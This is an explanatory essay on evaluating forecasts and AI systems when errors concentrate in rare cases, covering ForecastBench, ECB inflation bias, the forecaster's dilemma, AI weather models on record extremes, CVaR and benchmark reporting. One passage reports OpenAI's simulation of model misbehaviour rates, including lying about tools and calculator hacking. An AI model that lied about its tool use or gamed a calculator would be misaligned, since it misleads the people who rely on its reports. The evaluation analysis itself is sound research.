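Checking calibration within each group takes a lot of data, mainly because some groups are rare. Measuring a frequency near 50% to within 5 percentage points takes about 400 cases. If a group makes up 5% of cases and its forecasts are spread evenly over ten bins, checking every bin to that precision takes about 77,000 cases across all groups. For a group that makes up 0.05% of cases, it takes about 7.7 million.

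Adding more groups requires far fewer extra cases, because one case can count towards every group it belongs to. The main drawback is a higher risk of false alarms. Even if the forecasts were well calibrated in all 1,000 combinations of group and bin, about 50 would appear miscalibrated by chance at the usual 5% significance level. A standard correction for this requires only about four times as many cases as testing a single combination. But a regime that has just begun has no resolved cases, so nobody can yet check or correct the forecasts within it.

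### Prediction markets

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as a forecast. *The knowability of the future* examined about one million resolved contracts from four platforms, covering twelve domains. Overall, market probabilities closely matched how often events happened, despite some systematic biases.

Le (2026) examined the biases in more detail using 292 million trades on Kalshi and Polymarket. Calibration varied with the subject, the time left until the outcome and the size of the trade. On Kalshi, these factors and their interactions explained 87.3% of the variation. The main pattern was in politics, where prices on both exchanges stayed too close to 50%, so an event priced at 70 cents happened more than 70% of the time. Someone who trusted a political price because markets are calibrated in general would tend to underestimate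 the favourite's chances.

The two findings can both be true, because pooling a million contracts can dilute or cancel a bias in one domain. A figure for politics alone still averages routine votes with sudden crises.

### ForecastBench and its two question types

ForecastBench, a benchmark run by the Forecasting Research Institute, compares AI systems with superforecasters and publishes separate scores for two types of question. *Dataset questions* are generated automatically from series such as share prices and economic statistics, while *market questions* come from platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus. According to Epoch AI, a score of 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess.

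The overall score gives the two types equal weight, so a lead on dataset questions can hide a deficit on market questions. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* made a similar criticism in April 2026. It argued that dataset questions favour AI because they have long histories and clear base rates, while market questions include more of the new and unsettled situations that Good Judgment's clients ask about. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in this comparison because it sells its own superforecasters' forecasts to governments and companies. At the time, superforecasters led the best AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. The corresponding Brier scores were about 0.039 and 0.059, so the AI system's error was about 50% larger. On a preliminary leaderboard that counted only dataset questions, some AI models had already passed the superforecasters.

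That gap soon closed. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that a system from Cassi AI had ranked above the superforecasters on market questions. The institute agreed that these questions are in some ways the better test, since they often require judgement about new, one-off events. It considered the results more consistent with parity than with an AI lead. It also acknowledged that the superforecasters made their forecasts in 2024, so the comparison relies on a statistical extrapolation that becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the autumn.

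Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* replied that the superforecasters had worked largely alone in 2024 and had seldom updated their forecasts, which is not Good Judgment's normal practice. It also objected that the two question types overlap. For example, "Will July 2026 be the warmest July on record?" counts as a market question, although climate records will settle it.

A further objection is that AI systems may copy the market. The institute had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with market prices when its prompt included them. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), written under a pseudonym, compared ForecastBench's forecasters with the prices they had received. Of the 527 forecasters tested by 11 August, 442 had scored worse than the price and none had reliably beaten it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest. A system that copies the price may score well,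 but it also inherits the market's biases, such as the one in politics.

Newer evidence from a different contest supports near-parity. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that Metaculus's professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by only 0.26 points per question, a difference that was not statistically significant. Their lead had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. *Not So Fast* cited these contests as evidence that professionals were ahead "by a large margin", but that claim is now out of date.

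None of these comparisons shows who forecasts better during a regime change, because a question's source is a poor guide to whether conditions have changed. In an example from Good Judgment, markets moved towards expecting the US Federal Reserve to stop raising interest rates after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, while superforecasters barely changed their forecasts and turned out to be right. But the company chose this example, and the expected change didn't happen. The same steadiness leads to errors when a change is real, as it did when superforecasters underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, considers AI at least equal to the best humans on traditional questions, and thinks researchers now need to learn how its accuracy declines on other types.

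### Inflation forecasts that are biased above a threshold

Economists have found a similar problem in forecasts that give a single number instead of a probability. Granziera, Jalasjoki and Paloviita studied the European Central Bank's quarterly inflation forecasts from 1999 to 2023 in *The Bias of the ECB Inflation Projections* (2024), which the *Journal of Forecasting* published in 2025.

The usual test for bias checks whether the average error differs from zero. For the bank's forecasts, it didn't differ significantly at any single forecast length. The researchers then allowed the average error to differ depending on whether the inflation rate known to the bank at the time of the forecast was above or below a threshold, which they estimated from the data. The estimate was 1.8%, close to other economists' estimates of the rate the bank was actually aiming for. When inflation was above 1.8%,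 the bank's forecasts were too low on average, by 0.10 percentage points one quarter ahead and 0.37 points four quarters ahead. The bank expected inflation to return to target faster than it did.

Opposite errors cancelled only slightly. Below the threshold the forecasts were too high, but this bias was much smaller than the one above it and not statistically significant. The overall averages already leaned towards underprediction for every future quarter, and the overall bias became significant when Granziera and colleagues pooled several forecast lengths to get more data. Splitting the forecasts therefore mainly showed where the bias was, and *Knightian Uncertainty Dispatch* (2026), a newsletter on forecasting under structural change, goes too far when it describes the bias as invisible to averaged tests.

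The high-inflation regime also covered 58% of the observations, so it wasn't rare. Granziera and colleagues dropped the largest errors, including those from the financial crisis, the pandemic and the surge in energy prices, to keep them from driving the result. The study is therefore good evidence that an average can hide where a bias lies in normal times, but it doesn't measure how much of the bank's total error came from its worst quarters.

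The result also depends on the threshold. It was unchanged at 1.7% and 1.75% but lost statistical significance at 1.85% and 1.9%. Anyone who had chosen a round number such as 2% in advance might have missed it.

The cause remains uncertain. Wrong assumptions about oil prices explained some of the errors, but not why the errors differed between high and low inflation. Simple forecasting models had the opposite bias, predicting too much inflation when it was already high. The researchers suggest that the bank may have moved its forecasts closer to the target to steer public expectations, but they have no direct evidence.

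The test is fairer when the forecasts are sorted by the inflation rate known at the time. When Granziera and colleagues sorted them by the rate that followed, the bias four quarters ahead rose from 0.37 to 0.75 points. Some of that increase probably comes from the sorting itself, because periods of high inflation include those in which inflation rose unexpectedly. The same problem affects any score restricted to extreme outcomes.

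## Scoring forecasts of extreme events

Scoring forecasters only on extreme cases rewards exaggeration, even if most of the error lies in those cases. Suppose an event has a true 10% chance of happening each day. One forecaster says 10% every day and another says 90%. Their average Brier scores (lower is better) are as follows:

| | Always says 10% | Always says 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Days with the event | 0.81 | 0.01 |
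| Days without it | 0.01 | 0.81 |
| All days | 0.09 | 0.73 |

On event days, the exaggerator looks far better than the honest forecaster, and a forecaster who said 100% every day would look perfect. Over all days, the honest forecaster's score is about an eighth of the exaggerator's, where lower is better.

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) named the problem that forecasters who expect people to check their work only after a disaster do best by always predicting one. The paper's examples of scrutiny after a disaster include the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, which killed 309 people. A court convicted six scientists and an official of manslaughter after a trial over their failure to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court later acquitted the scientists.

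Forecasts of quantities have the same problem. Lerch and colleagues simulated 10,000 outcomes of a partly predictable quantity. One forecaster knew the predictable part, another always gave the long-run average, and an "extremist" added 2.5 to the first forecaster's number every time.

| Mean squared error | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the predictable part | 0.67 | 2.12 |
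| Always gives the average | 0.99 | 4.30 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

The extremist forecaster scored by far the worst overall but the best on the highest outcomes. When enough of the outcome was predictable, the forecaster that was best overall also scored best on the extremes, so the dilemma matters most for events that are hard to predict, such as earthquakes and recessions.

Giving extreme cases more weight, instead of dropping the others, reduces the problem but does not remove it. If the true chance of an event is p and event days count w times, the forecast with the best expected Brier score is wp / (wp + 1 − p) rather than p. With a true chance of 10% and event days counted ten times, the best-scoring forecast is 53%.

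Scoring forecasts only on extreme outcomes can give results that make no sense, even with real data. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US inflation from 1985 to 2011. When they scored only the quarters with the highest inflation, about a tenth of the total, all four seemed better at predicting inflation a year ahead than in the current quarter.

### Grouping cases in advance

Evaluators can avoid the dilemma by grouping cases by something known before the outcome, such as the forecast, and never by the outcome. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (Tichy, 2023) proposes grouping by forecast when evaluating predictions of supermarket sales.

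For example, suppose half of a shop's items sell 5 a day on average and the other half sell 15, and a forecaster knows which are which. Sales vary by chance, so some items sell 20 on a given day. Nearly all of those had a forecast of 15, which looks like a serious underestimate, while every item that sold nothing looks overestimated. If the shop groups the items by forecast instead, average sales in each group match the forecast, which correctly shows that the forecasts are unbiased.

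Splitting the total error by outcome is still a valid way to show where the error lies, as long as every case stays in the total. But a large error share doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. In the first example, event days account for 0.081 of the honest forecaster's 0.09 error, or 90%, and nobody with the same information could have done better. The rule also has a limitation, because no advance grouping can isolate a break in a trend that nothing distinguished beforehand.

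One of OpenAI's comparisons breaks the rule by scoring only the 11 categories of misbehaviour whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, which nobody knew until after the release. OpenAI's deployment simulation, which replays old conversations with a new model, beat the persistence baseline in 8 of them. But the baseline misses all 11 because it predicts no change. A forecaster who knew nothing about the new model could toss a coin for each category to decide whether to multiply or divide its last rate by 1.5. That forecaster would beat the baseline in about half of the 11 categories on average, and in at least 8 of them about 11% of the time.

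OpenAI could instead have grouped the categories by how much the simulation predicted they would change. Some of the largest predicted changes were very accurate. The simulation predicted that lying about tools would triple, which it did, and it exactly predicted the fall in violent wrongdoing from 24.9 to 15.9 cases per 100,000 answers. But it also predicted that harassment, fabricated facts and calculator hacking would each fall by at least a third, and all three rose.

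Williams and colleagues avoided this problem in their main preregistered test, which used all 20 categories, but not in their comparison with difficult prompts. The simulation correctly predicted the direction of 12 of the 13 large changes, compared with 7 for the difficult prompts. Over all 27 changes, its lead shrinks to 20 against 16. There is a reasonable case for setting small changes aside, since their direction may be chance, but readers need both results.

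### Weighting a region of values

Evaluators who care mainly about extremes can still emphasise them without selecting cases by outcome. The method needs forecasts that give probabilities for a whole range of values. Let F(z) be the forecast probability that the outcome will be at most z, and let y be the actual outcome. The *continuous ranked probability score* (CRPS) is

CRPS = ∫ (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz,

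where 1{y ≤ z} is 1 if the outcome is at most z and 0 otherwise. For each z, the squared term is the Brier score for the question "Will the outcome be at most z?", and the integral adds these scores up over all values of z. The *threshold-weighted* version includes a weight:

twCRPS = ∫ w(z) (F(z) − 1{y ≤ z})² dz.

Someone interested in temperatures above 40°C can set w(z) to 1 for thresholds z above 40°C and 0 for those below. The score then counts only the probabilities forecast for thresholds above 40°C, but it counts them every day, including mild days. Because the weight depends on the threshold and not on the observed temperature, forecasters still get the best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe.

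Suppose the temperature reaches 42°C on 10% of days and 35°C on the rest. An honest forecaster reports these probabilities, so F(z) is 0.9 between 40 and 42. On a hot day, each of those two degrees contributes 0.9² = 0.81, for a score of 1.62. On a mild day, each contributes 0.1² = 0.01, for a score of 0.02. The average score is 0.1 × 1.62 + 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.18.

| Forecast (otherwise 35°C) | Score on hot days | Score on mild days | Average |
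|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of 42°C | 1.62 | 0.02 | 0.18 |
| 90% chance of 42°C | 0.02 | 1.62 | 1.46 |
| 10% chance of 41°C | 1.81 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

The exaggerator still scores best on hot days but scores badly overall. The forecaster in the last row gives the right probability but underestimates the heat by one degree, which makes the average slightly worse.

The weighted score also restored the correct order of the three simulated forecasters, with 0.018 for the one who knew the predictable part, 0.019 for the one who gave the average and 0.575 for the extremist. But the first two scores are so close that it would take a lot of data to tell those forecasters apart. Lerch and colleagues found that weighted scores were often no better than ordinary ones at identifying the better of two forecasts, and sometimes worse.

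A sample may contain no extreme cases. If an event has a 1-in-1,000 chance each day, 100 days will pass without one about 90% of the time. In those 100 days, a forecaster who calls the event impossible gets a better score than one who gives the correct probability. Weighting doesn't make up for missing data, so an evaluator has to choose a threshold that enough outcomes will cross.

### Record-breaking weather

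Weather forecasting is the best-measured test of these ideas in AI, because forecasters can check their predictions within days at hundreds of thousands of places. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared three AI models (GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi) with HRES, the high-resolution physics-based forecast from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. A record was any value more extreme than all those for the same place and calendar month in 1979–2017. In 2020 there were 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, although one heatwave can set records at many neighbouring places.

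The AI models mostly had smaller errors than HRES over all cases, but HRES did better on record-breaking cases at almost every forecast length. The AI models underestimated heat records by an amount that grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the temperature broke the record. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the models have a structural problem with conditions beyond their training data. In a press release from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT, 2026), one of the researchers said that physics-based models "remain indispensable" for the most extreme events.

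Selecting records by outcome can produce this pattern, which looks like a good average hiding concentrated error, even when neither forecast has better information. Suppose temperatures at one place follow a bell curve with a mean of 30°C and a standard deviation of 4. A physical model's forecast equals the true temperature plus a random error with a standard deviation of 3. An AI model that has the same information and minimises squared error will move this forecast 36% of the way back towards 30, because an extreme forecast is probably partly error.

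| Root mean square error | All days | Days that reach 42°C |
|---|---|---|
| Physical model | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| AI model | 2.4 | 4.7 |

Anyone could convert one forecast into the other, yet the AI model scores better overall and worse on the hottest days. Its average underestimate also grows by 0.36 degrees for each extra degree of heat, similar to the pattern in the real data.

Zhang and colleagues checked for the forecaster's dilemma. They repeated the comparison on cases where both HRES and a version of GraphCast had forecast a record, and HRES still did better. Selecting cases by forecast is sound, but this check omits every record that either model failed to predict. They also compared hits with false alarms at a range of warning thresholds, and HRES again did better. That result is harder to dismiss, because lowering the threshold should largely compensate for forecasts that stay too close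 to the average.

Which model forecasts extremes best can depend on the data used as the truth. The main comparison measured the AI models' errors against ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a forecasting model, but measured HRES's errors against its own starting states (HRES-fc0). In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) repeated part of the study on a coarser grid and used the same truth for every model. For two-day forecasts of heat and cold records identified in ERA5, all three AI models had smaller errors than HRES when ERA5 was the truth, but HRES had the smallest errors when HRES-fc0 was the truth. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors either way.

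#### Two studies of probabilistic models

The AI models in the first study gave one number for each place and time. Newer models produce an *ensemble*, a set of possible futures from which a user can estimate the probability of a record. Two studies from October 2026 compared these newer models with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, using weather over land in 2022. Both set their record thresholds from earlier years and scored every case, including those without a record.

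*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) tests two AI models on heat. The table shows how much better or worse their Brier scores for records were than those of the physics-based ensemble.

| Data used as the truth | Forecast length | WeatherNext 2 | WeatherGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES-fc0 | 72 hours | 24% better | 21% better |
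| ERA5 | 72 hours | Worse | Worse |
| ERA5 | 84 hours | Better | Better |
| 5,778 weather stations | 72 hours | 10% better | 7% better |
| 5,778 weather stations | 84 hours | 19% better | 16% better |

The 72-hour forecasts were for midnight in London and the 84-hour forecasts for noon, so comparing the two lengths mostly means comparing night with day. The choice of data matters this much partly because the datasets differ on which records occurred. HRES-fc0 had 795,818 heat records in 2022 and ERA5 had 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. AI models also pick up the quirks of their training data. Both models in the table had been adapted to HRES-fc0, while an older one trained on ERA5 did worst when scored against HRES-fc0 but beat the physics-based ensemble when scored against ERA5. The station results are therefore the most useful, although both datasets also draw on station measurements.

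Wessel and colleagues also counted the records that each ensemble missed, meaning those hotter than every one of its members. The physics-based ensemble missed 39–45% of records, compared with 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. A statistically corrected version of the physics-based ensemble missed 9–16%, but it forecast records about 39% too often. Its Brier score, which includes those false alarms, was only 14% better than the uncorrected ensemble's. Judged by missed records alone, it would have looked as good as the AI models.

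Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI models on heat, cold and wind, with ERA5 as the main reference. At 48 hours, the AI models' threshold-weighted scores were 18–34% better than the physics-based ensemble's for heat records and 34–41% better for cold. At ten days, the advantage shrank to 2–10% for heat and 9–17% for cold. Three of the models also scored 16–19% better on wind at 48 hours, but GenCast-mini, a deliberately small model, scored 29% worse.

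The researchers then split each improvement into a part from records and a part from all other cases. For heat at 48 hours, about 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement came from cases without a record, where it gave lower probability to records that didn't happen. On the heat records that did happen, its whole forecast scored 3% worse than the physics-based ensemble's. The other three models improved on both parts. Avoiding false alarms is a skill, but WeatherNext 2's better score offers little to someone who wants earlier warning of record heat.

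The advantage on heat grew to 55–62% for temperatures that exceeded the old record by twice the typical year-to-year variation. Only 28 such cases occurred, some probably from the same heatwave. The physics-based ensemble also forecast these extreme records about eight times too often. Van Velthoven and colleagues note that part of the AI models' advantage may come from using ERA5 to set the thresholds, because the physics-based model has a slightly different climate.

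#### Which conclusions survive

Single-number AI forecasts tend to understate record heat, and anyone who issues warnings from them should allow for this. The evidence does not show that AI models in general are unable to forecast beyond past extremes. Zhang and colleagues expected probabilistic models to have similar difficulties because they learn from the same data, but for heat those models did better than the leading physics-based ensemble, and weather station data support this result. How much better they did is much less certain. The early finding holds up best for wind, because HRES's smaller errors on wind records didn't depend on the reference data.

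Both October studies base their main results on a single year, 2022, and neither tested rain or tropical cyclones. A local record is also a limited test of new conditions, because a model's global training data may include similar weather from elsewhere.

### How gains and losses are spread

A sound score still usually ends up as an average, and two forecasters with the same average can have very different bad periods. Goulet Coulombe (2026), in *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting*, adapts measures that investors use for this problem. The starting point is the forecaster's gain over a benchmark in each period:

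gain = benchmark's error − forecaster's error.

The method counts every period, whether or not its outcome was extreme, so it avoids the forecaster's dilemma. Suppose a steady forecaster gains 2 points in each of eight quarters and loses 3 in each of two others, with at least two winning quarters between the two losses. An erratic forecaster gains 3 points in each of nine quarters and loses 17 in the tenth.

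| Measure | Steady | Erratic |
|---|---|---|
| Average gain | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Sharpe ratio (average gain divided by its standard deviation) | 0.47 | 0.16 |
| Sortino ratio (the same, but counting only losses as risk) | 0.75 | 0.19 |
| Omega ratio (total gains divided by total losses) | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| Maximum drawdown (largest fall in the running total) | 3 | 17 |

The Sortino ratio's divisor is the square root of the average squared loss, with winning periods counted as zero. Goulet Coulombe also proposes an *Edge Ratio*, which compares a forecaster with its best rival in each period. It divides the total margin of the forecaster's wins by the total margin of its defeats, then multiplies the result by the number of rivals. A forecaster that always comes second scores zero, no matter how good its average performance is.

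On US economic data from 2007 to 2019, these measures changed some rankings. When predicting economic growth one quarter ahead, a neural network had a larger average gain than the Survey of Professional Forecasters but a lower Sortino ratio (1.09 versus 1.80). The survey's forecasts rarely did much worse than the benchmark. Another machine-learning method had a higher Sortino ratio than both, at 2.85. On the 48,000 monthly series in the M4 forecasting competition, the new rankings broadly matched the ordinary ones.

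The results are less informative about sudden breaks. Goulet Coulombe left out 2020, when the pandemic began, to keep it from distorting the estimates, so the measures exclude what was probably the largest shock of the period. Only one model, which Goulet Coulombe had developed, still beat the benchmark on inflation after 2021, and that comparison covers only about 14 quarters.

The ratios can also favor forecasts that stay too close to the benchmark. Suppose a forecaster's best estimate always differs from the benchmark by the same amount, and the remaining errors are random. If the forecaster reports the midpoint between the two instead, the average improvement in squared error over the benchmark falls by a quarter, but its standard deviation falls by half. The Sharpe ratio therefore rises by 50%, even though the forecasts are worse. Ranking forecasters by this ratio alone would encourage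 them to stay close to the benchmark, which is especially harmful if the benchmark predicts no change and conditions are about to shift.

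## Reporting results so that concentrated error shows

In *Rethink reporting of evaluation results in AI*, published in *Science* in April 2023, Burnell, Schellaert and colleagues made an early general case for more detailed reporting. They described a system that classified faces as male or female with 90% accuracy but misclassified women with darker skin 34.5% of the time and men with lighter skin 0.8% of the time. Testing it only on light-skinned faces would have raised its measured accuracy without changing the system. They asked researchers to break results down by features likely to affect performance, to design benchmarks that vary those features, and to publish the result and annotations for every test case.

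When a few rare cases may do most of the harm, a report needs six things besides its average.

| What to report | What readers learn | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Results by regime, with case counts and error shares | Where the failures are, and how certain each rate is | Labelling every case and testing enough rare ones |
| An upper bound wherever no failure appeared | How much a clean result rules out | Easy to calculate, but a tighter bound takes more tests |
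| Frequency and severity, separately | Whether the common failures are also the harmful ones | A severity scale and someone to apply it |
| A tail measure | How bad the worst cases are | Graded scores or repeated runs, and a noisier result |
| Item-level data (results for each test question or run) | Patterns that the report's own groups miss | Formatting, privacy, leaked questions and misuse |
| A list of regimes not tested | Where the results may not apply | Little work, but the product looks less thoroughly tested |

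### Counts, traffic and severity

A failure rate of 30% could come from three failures in ten tests or from 300 in 1,000. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 65% in the first case but only from 27% to 33% in the second, so readers need the counts as well as the rate. When there are no failures, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the true rate, so 200 tests without a failure mean "up to 1.5%", not "0%".

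Error shares also depend on how common each kind of request is in real use. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, suggest multiplying the two:

estimated frequency of failures = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real requests.

Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of a benchmark's requests about self-harm and 95.1% of those involving hate or toxicity. These subjects made up 0.05% and 0.14% of requests in WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Multiplying each share by the fraction of benchmark requests the model failed to refuse gives about 11 failures per million requests for self-harm and 69 for hate or toxicity. The second figure is about six times the first, although the refusal rates differ by less than three percentage points. These estimates are rough because they assume that real requests are as hard to handle as the benchmark's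 and that WildChat resembles the service in question.

The formula also leaves out severity. One harmful answer about self-harm could easily matter more than six hateful ones, so a report should give severity its own column. Of the 210 safety benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 166 (79%) rely mainly or entirely on pass/fail rates. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled reason for their levels. The researchers coded the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative.

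Publishing only the product of frequency and severity hides the problem again. For example, the same review estimates what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform with 3.6 million queries a year. It assumes that about 1% of queries are relevant attacks, that 0.6% of those succeed, that 0.2% of the successes lead to legal action, and that each case costs $31,591. The product is about $14,000 a year, which the review rounds to $10,000. These figures imply 0.43 cases a year, so the platform would pay nothing in about two years out of three and at least $31,591 in each of the others.

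The estimate also depends on which average is used. The $31,591 is an average on a logarithmic scale, which is closer to a typical case than to the ordinary mean. In the review, a severe case, two standard deviations higher on that scale, costs $2.9 million. If the costs follow a bell curve on the logarithmic scale, their ordinary mean is about $400,000, and the expected cost rises from $14,000 to about $175,000 a year.

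### The average over the worst cases

*CVaR* (conditional value at risk) is the average loss over the worst X% of cases, where X is stated. Calculating it for the worst 5% means sorting the cases from most to least harmful and averaging the losses in the first 5%.

Suppose two models answer the same 100 prompts. Model A has a harm score of 0.02 on every prompt. Model B scores 1 on two prompts and 0 on the other 98. Both have a total of 2 and a mean of 0.02. The worst 5% is five prompts, which gives

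CVaR of A = (5 × 0.02) / 5 = 0.02

CVaR of B = (1 + 1 + 0 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 0.40.

A common formula averages every loss at or above the 95th percentile, which can include too many cases when many have the same score. Model B's 95th percentile is 0, so the formula averages all 100 prompts and returns 0.02, the ordinary mean. Averaging a fixed number of the worst cases avoids this.

CVaR also adds nothing to a pass/fail rate. If fewer than 5% of cases fail, all the failures are among the worst 5%, and CVaR is just 20 times the mean. It becomes useful when judges grade the severity of each answer or when testers sample each prompt many times. Suppose A's score of 0.02 means a 2% chance of failing on any prompt, while B always fails on the same two. With one pass/fail answer per prompt, each model would fail about twice, and both would have a CVaR of about 0.40. Fifty answers per prompt would separate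 them. Even then, A's estimated CVaR would be about 0.07 instead of the true 0.02, because its five worst prompts would be the ones that failed most often by chance.

#### What SHARP found

Abhishek, Bandopadhyay and Erickson (2026), in *SHARP*, used CVaR as the main measure in a test of eleven language models on 901 socially sensitive prompts. Three models acted as judges. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 each rated every answer from 0 to 1 for bias (b), unfairness (f), ethical problems (e) and factual unreliability (k). The combined score is

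L = −log[(1 − b)(1 − f)(1 − e)(1 − k)].

An answer rated 0.1 on all four gets 0.42, and one rated 0.5 on all four gets 2.77. The table shows five of the models. The last column gives the share of total error that comes from the worst 5% of prompts, calculated as 0.05 × CVaR / mean.

| Model | Mean | CVaR (worst 5%) | Error share of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.158 | 1.689 | 53% |
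| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.449 | 3.782 | 42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.463 | 3.499 | 38% |
| GPT-4o | 0.748 | 4.519 | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.154 | 8.397 | 19% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a slightly lower mean than Gemini 1.5 Pro but a higher CVaR, so someone worried about the worst answers might prefer Gemini. This is the only pair among the eleven models whose order differs between the two measures. The two models' 95% intervals overlap on both measures, so even this reversal could be due to chance.

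Otherwise the mean and CVaR rank the models identically. CVaR also has a rank correlation of 0.98 with a simpler average, the mean estimated chance of any harm. GPT-OSS-120B and DeepSeek-Chat rank seventh and eighth on both the mean and CVaR, although the paper presents them as a "decision flip" between mean and tail risk. In the main results, no two models with means within 20% of each other differ by more than 13% in CVaR, but the abstract reports that models with similar average risk can differ more than twofold in the tail.

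The mean would therefore have been almost as good for choosing between these models. The tail scores are more useful for deciding what to fix. On the worst 5% of prompts, bias contributed 44% of the score for Llama 3.3 70B, while factual unreliability was the largest contributor for Gemini 1.5 Pro, at 31%. Measured by error share, the safest model had the most concentrated harm. However, these shares depend on the logarithmic scale, and Abhishek and colleagues treat the scores as rankings, not as amounts of real-world harm.

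CVaR has a wider margin of error than the mean because it uses fewer cases, here about 45 prompts per model. For Llama 3.1 405B, the 95% interval for CVaR runs from 6.9 to 10.2, compared with 2.00 to 2.31 for the mean. The study also sampled only one answer per prompt, had no human ratings to check the judges against, and used two of the tested models among its judges. A low score could also mean that a model refused to answer.

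### Why the worst group often looks worse than it is

The main objection to breaking results down is noise. Suppose a benchmark has 50 groups of 20 items, and the model's true failure rate is 10% in every group. In nearly four out of five such tests, the worst group will show a failure rate of 25% or 30% by chance. On average, about six groups will show no failures. A report that highlighted the best and worst groups would describe differences that don't exist.

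Larger groups help. With 200 items in each, the worst of the 50 groups would typically have a measured error rate of about 15%. But that takes 10,000 items instead of 1,000, and items from rare regimes are the hardest to collect.

Choosing the important groups in advance also helps. A tester who examines all 50 groups and wants at most a 5% chance of a false alarm needs eight failures in a group of 20 to treat it as different from the rest. A group with a true failure rate of 25% would reach that threshold only 10% of the time. If the tester had named that group beforehand, five failures would be enough, and the test would detect it 59% of the time. Burnell and colleagues recommend specifying important features in advance where possible and correcting for multiple comparisons. The groups should also depend on something known before the model answers, for the same reason as with forecasts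 of extreme events.

Another remedy is to retest the worst group on fresh items. With 200 new items, the measured failure rate would probably fall between 6% and 14% if the true rate were 10%, and between 19% and 31% if it were 25%. This requires far fewer new items than enlarging all 50 groups. The new items must come from the same regime, and the report should give the second result as the estimate, because the first was selected for being high.

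Statisticians can also pull small-group estimates towards the overall mean, a method called *shrinkage*. One version is

adjusted rate = (failures + m × overall rate) / (items + m),

where m sets the strength of the pull. If groups seem to differ little beyond chance, m should be large. With an overall rate of 10% and m = 60, a group with six failures in 20 moves from 30% to 15%. A group with 60 failures in 200 moves only to 25%, because its own data outweigh the adjustment.

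Shrinkage usually reduces the average error of the estimates, but it can hide a rare regime in which failures are concentrated. It would lower the estimated failure rate of a group with 14 failures in 20 from 70% to 25%, although 14 failures would be very unlikely if the true rate were 10%. This happens because the calculation assumes that very bad groups are rare, and so moves the group's estimate towards those of the other groups. A report that uses shrinkage should therefore print the raw counts beside the adjusted rates.

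### Regimes nobody has named

These remedies only work if someone has already thought of the right groups. The position paper *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) gives an example where nobody had. It examines 1,000 questions from bAbI Task 15, an older test of basic deduction. In a typical question, the premises are that wolves are afraid of mice and Emily is a wolf, and the task is to say what Emily is afraid of.

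The researchers grouped the questions by which models tended to answer them correctly. This largely divided the questions by their correct answer. All 240 questions with the answer "sheep" fell into one group, and 326 of the 332 with the answer "wolf" fell into another. So some of the difference between models came from which animal they tended to pick, not how well they reasoned. Few people would have thought to report results separately for questions whose answer is "wolf".

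Breakdowns by subject can miss such patterns too. Yu and colleagues cite research in which requests labelled "violent wrongdoing" split into distinct clusters, such as practical planning and fictional role-play. Burnell and colleagues suggest using regression or deep learning to find features that predict failure. Such a search tries many groups, so it will also find false patterns. The tester needs to confirm the result on data the search didn't use.

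A search can only find regimes that appear in the data, but a report can at least list what it left out, such as long conversations, certain languages or access to tools. Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks (34%) explicitly state which risks they don't cover. According to the review, 170 benchmarks test known risks with predetermined triggers, and 33 search for new examples of risks that researchers already anticipate. Five apply well-documented machine-learning problems, such as performance on unfamiliar data, to safety, and only two look for entirely unforeseen behaviour.

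A list of untested regimes will also be incomplete, because nobody can list a regime they haven't imagined. It still helps users recognise some cases where the published failure rate doesn't apply. If the list shows that testers used only single requests, a company building a companion chatbot knows it needs its own tests.

### Item-level data

Publishing the result for every item lets other people group the items in ways the original testers didn't consider. If a benchmark has no useful labels, outsiders who can see the questions can add their own. They can also use the per-item results to calculate CVaR or the probability of several successes in a row without running the model again.

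Few researchers published such data when Burnell and colleagues made their proposal. They cited a 2018 analysis that found only 4% of papers at leading AI conferences fully reported their results. They also described an AI system that was better overall than six radiologists at detecting breast cancer in screening images. Detailed results showed that it missed several cancers that all six had caught. A hospital that knew only the overall result might have replaced its radiologists with the system instead of using both.

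By 2026, researchers had begun to build shared archives. OpenEval, which accompanies *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items. Coverage is uneven, from 11 to 252 models per dataset. The archive uses one format to store the question, the exact input each model received, the test settings, the answer and its scores.

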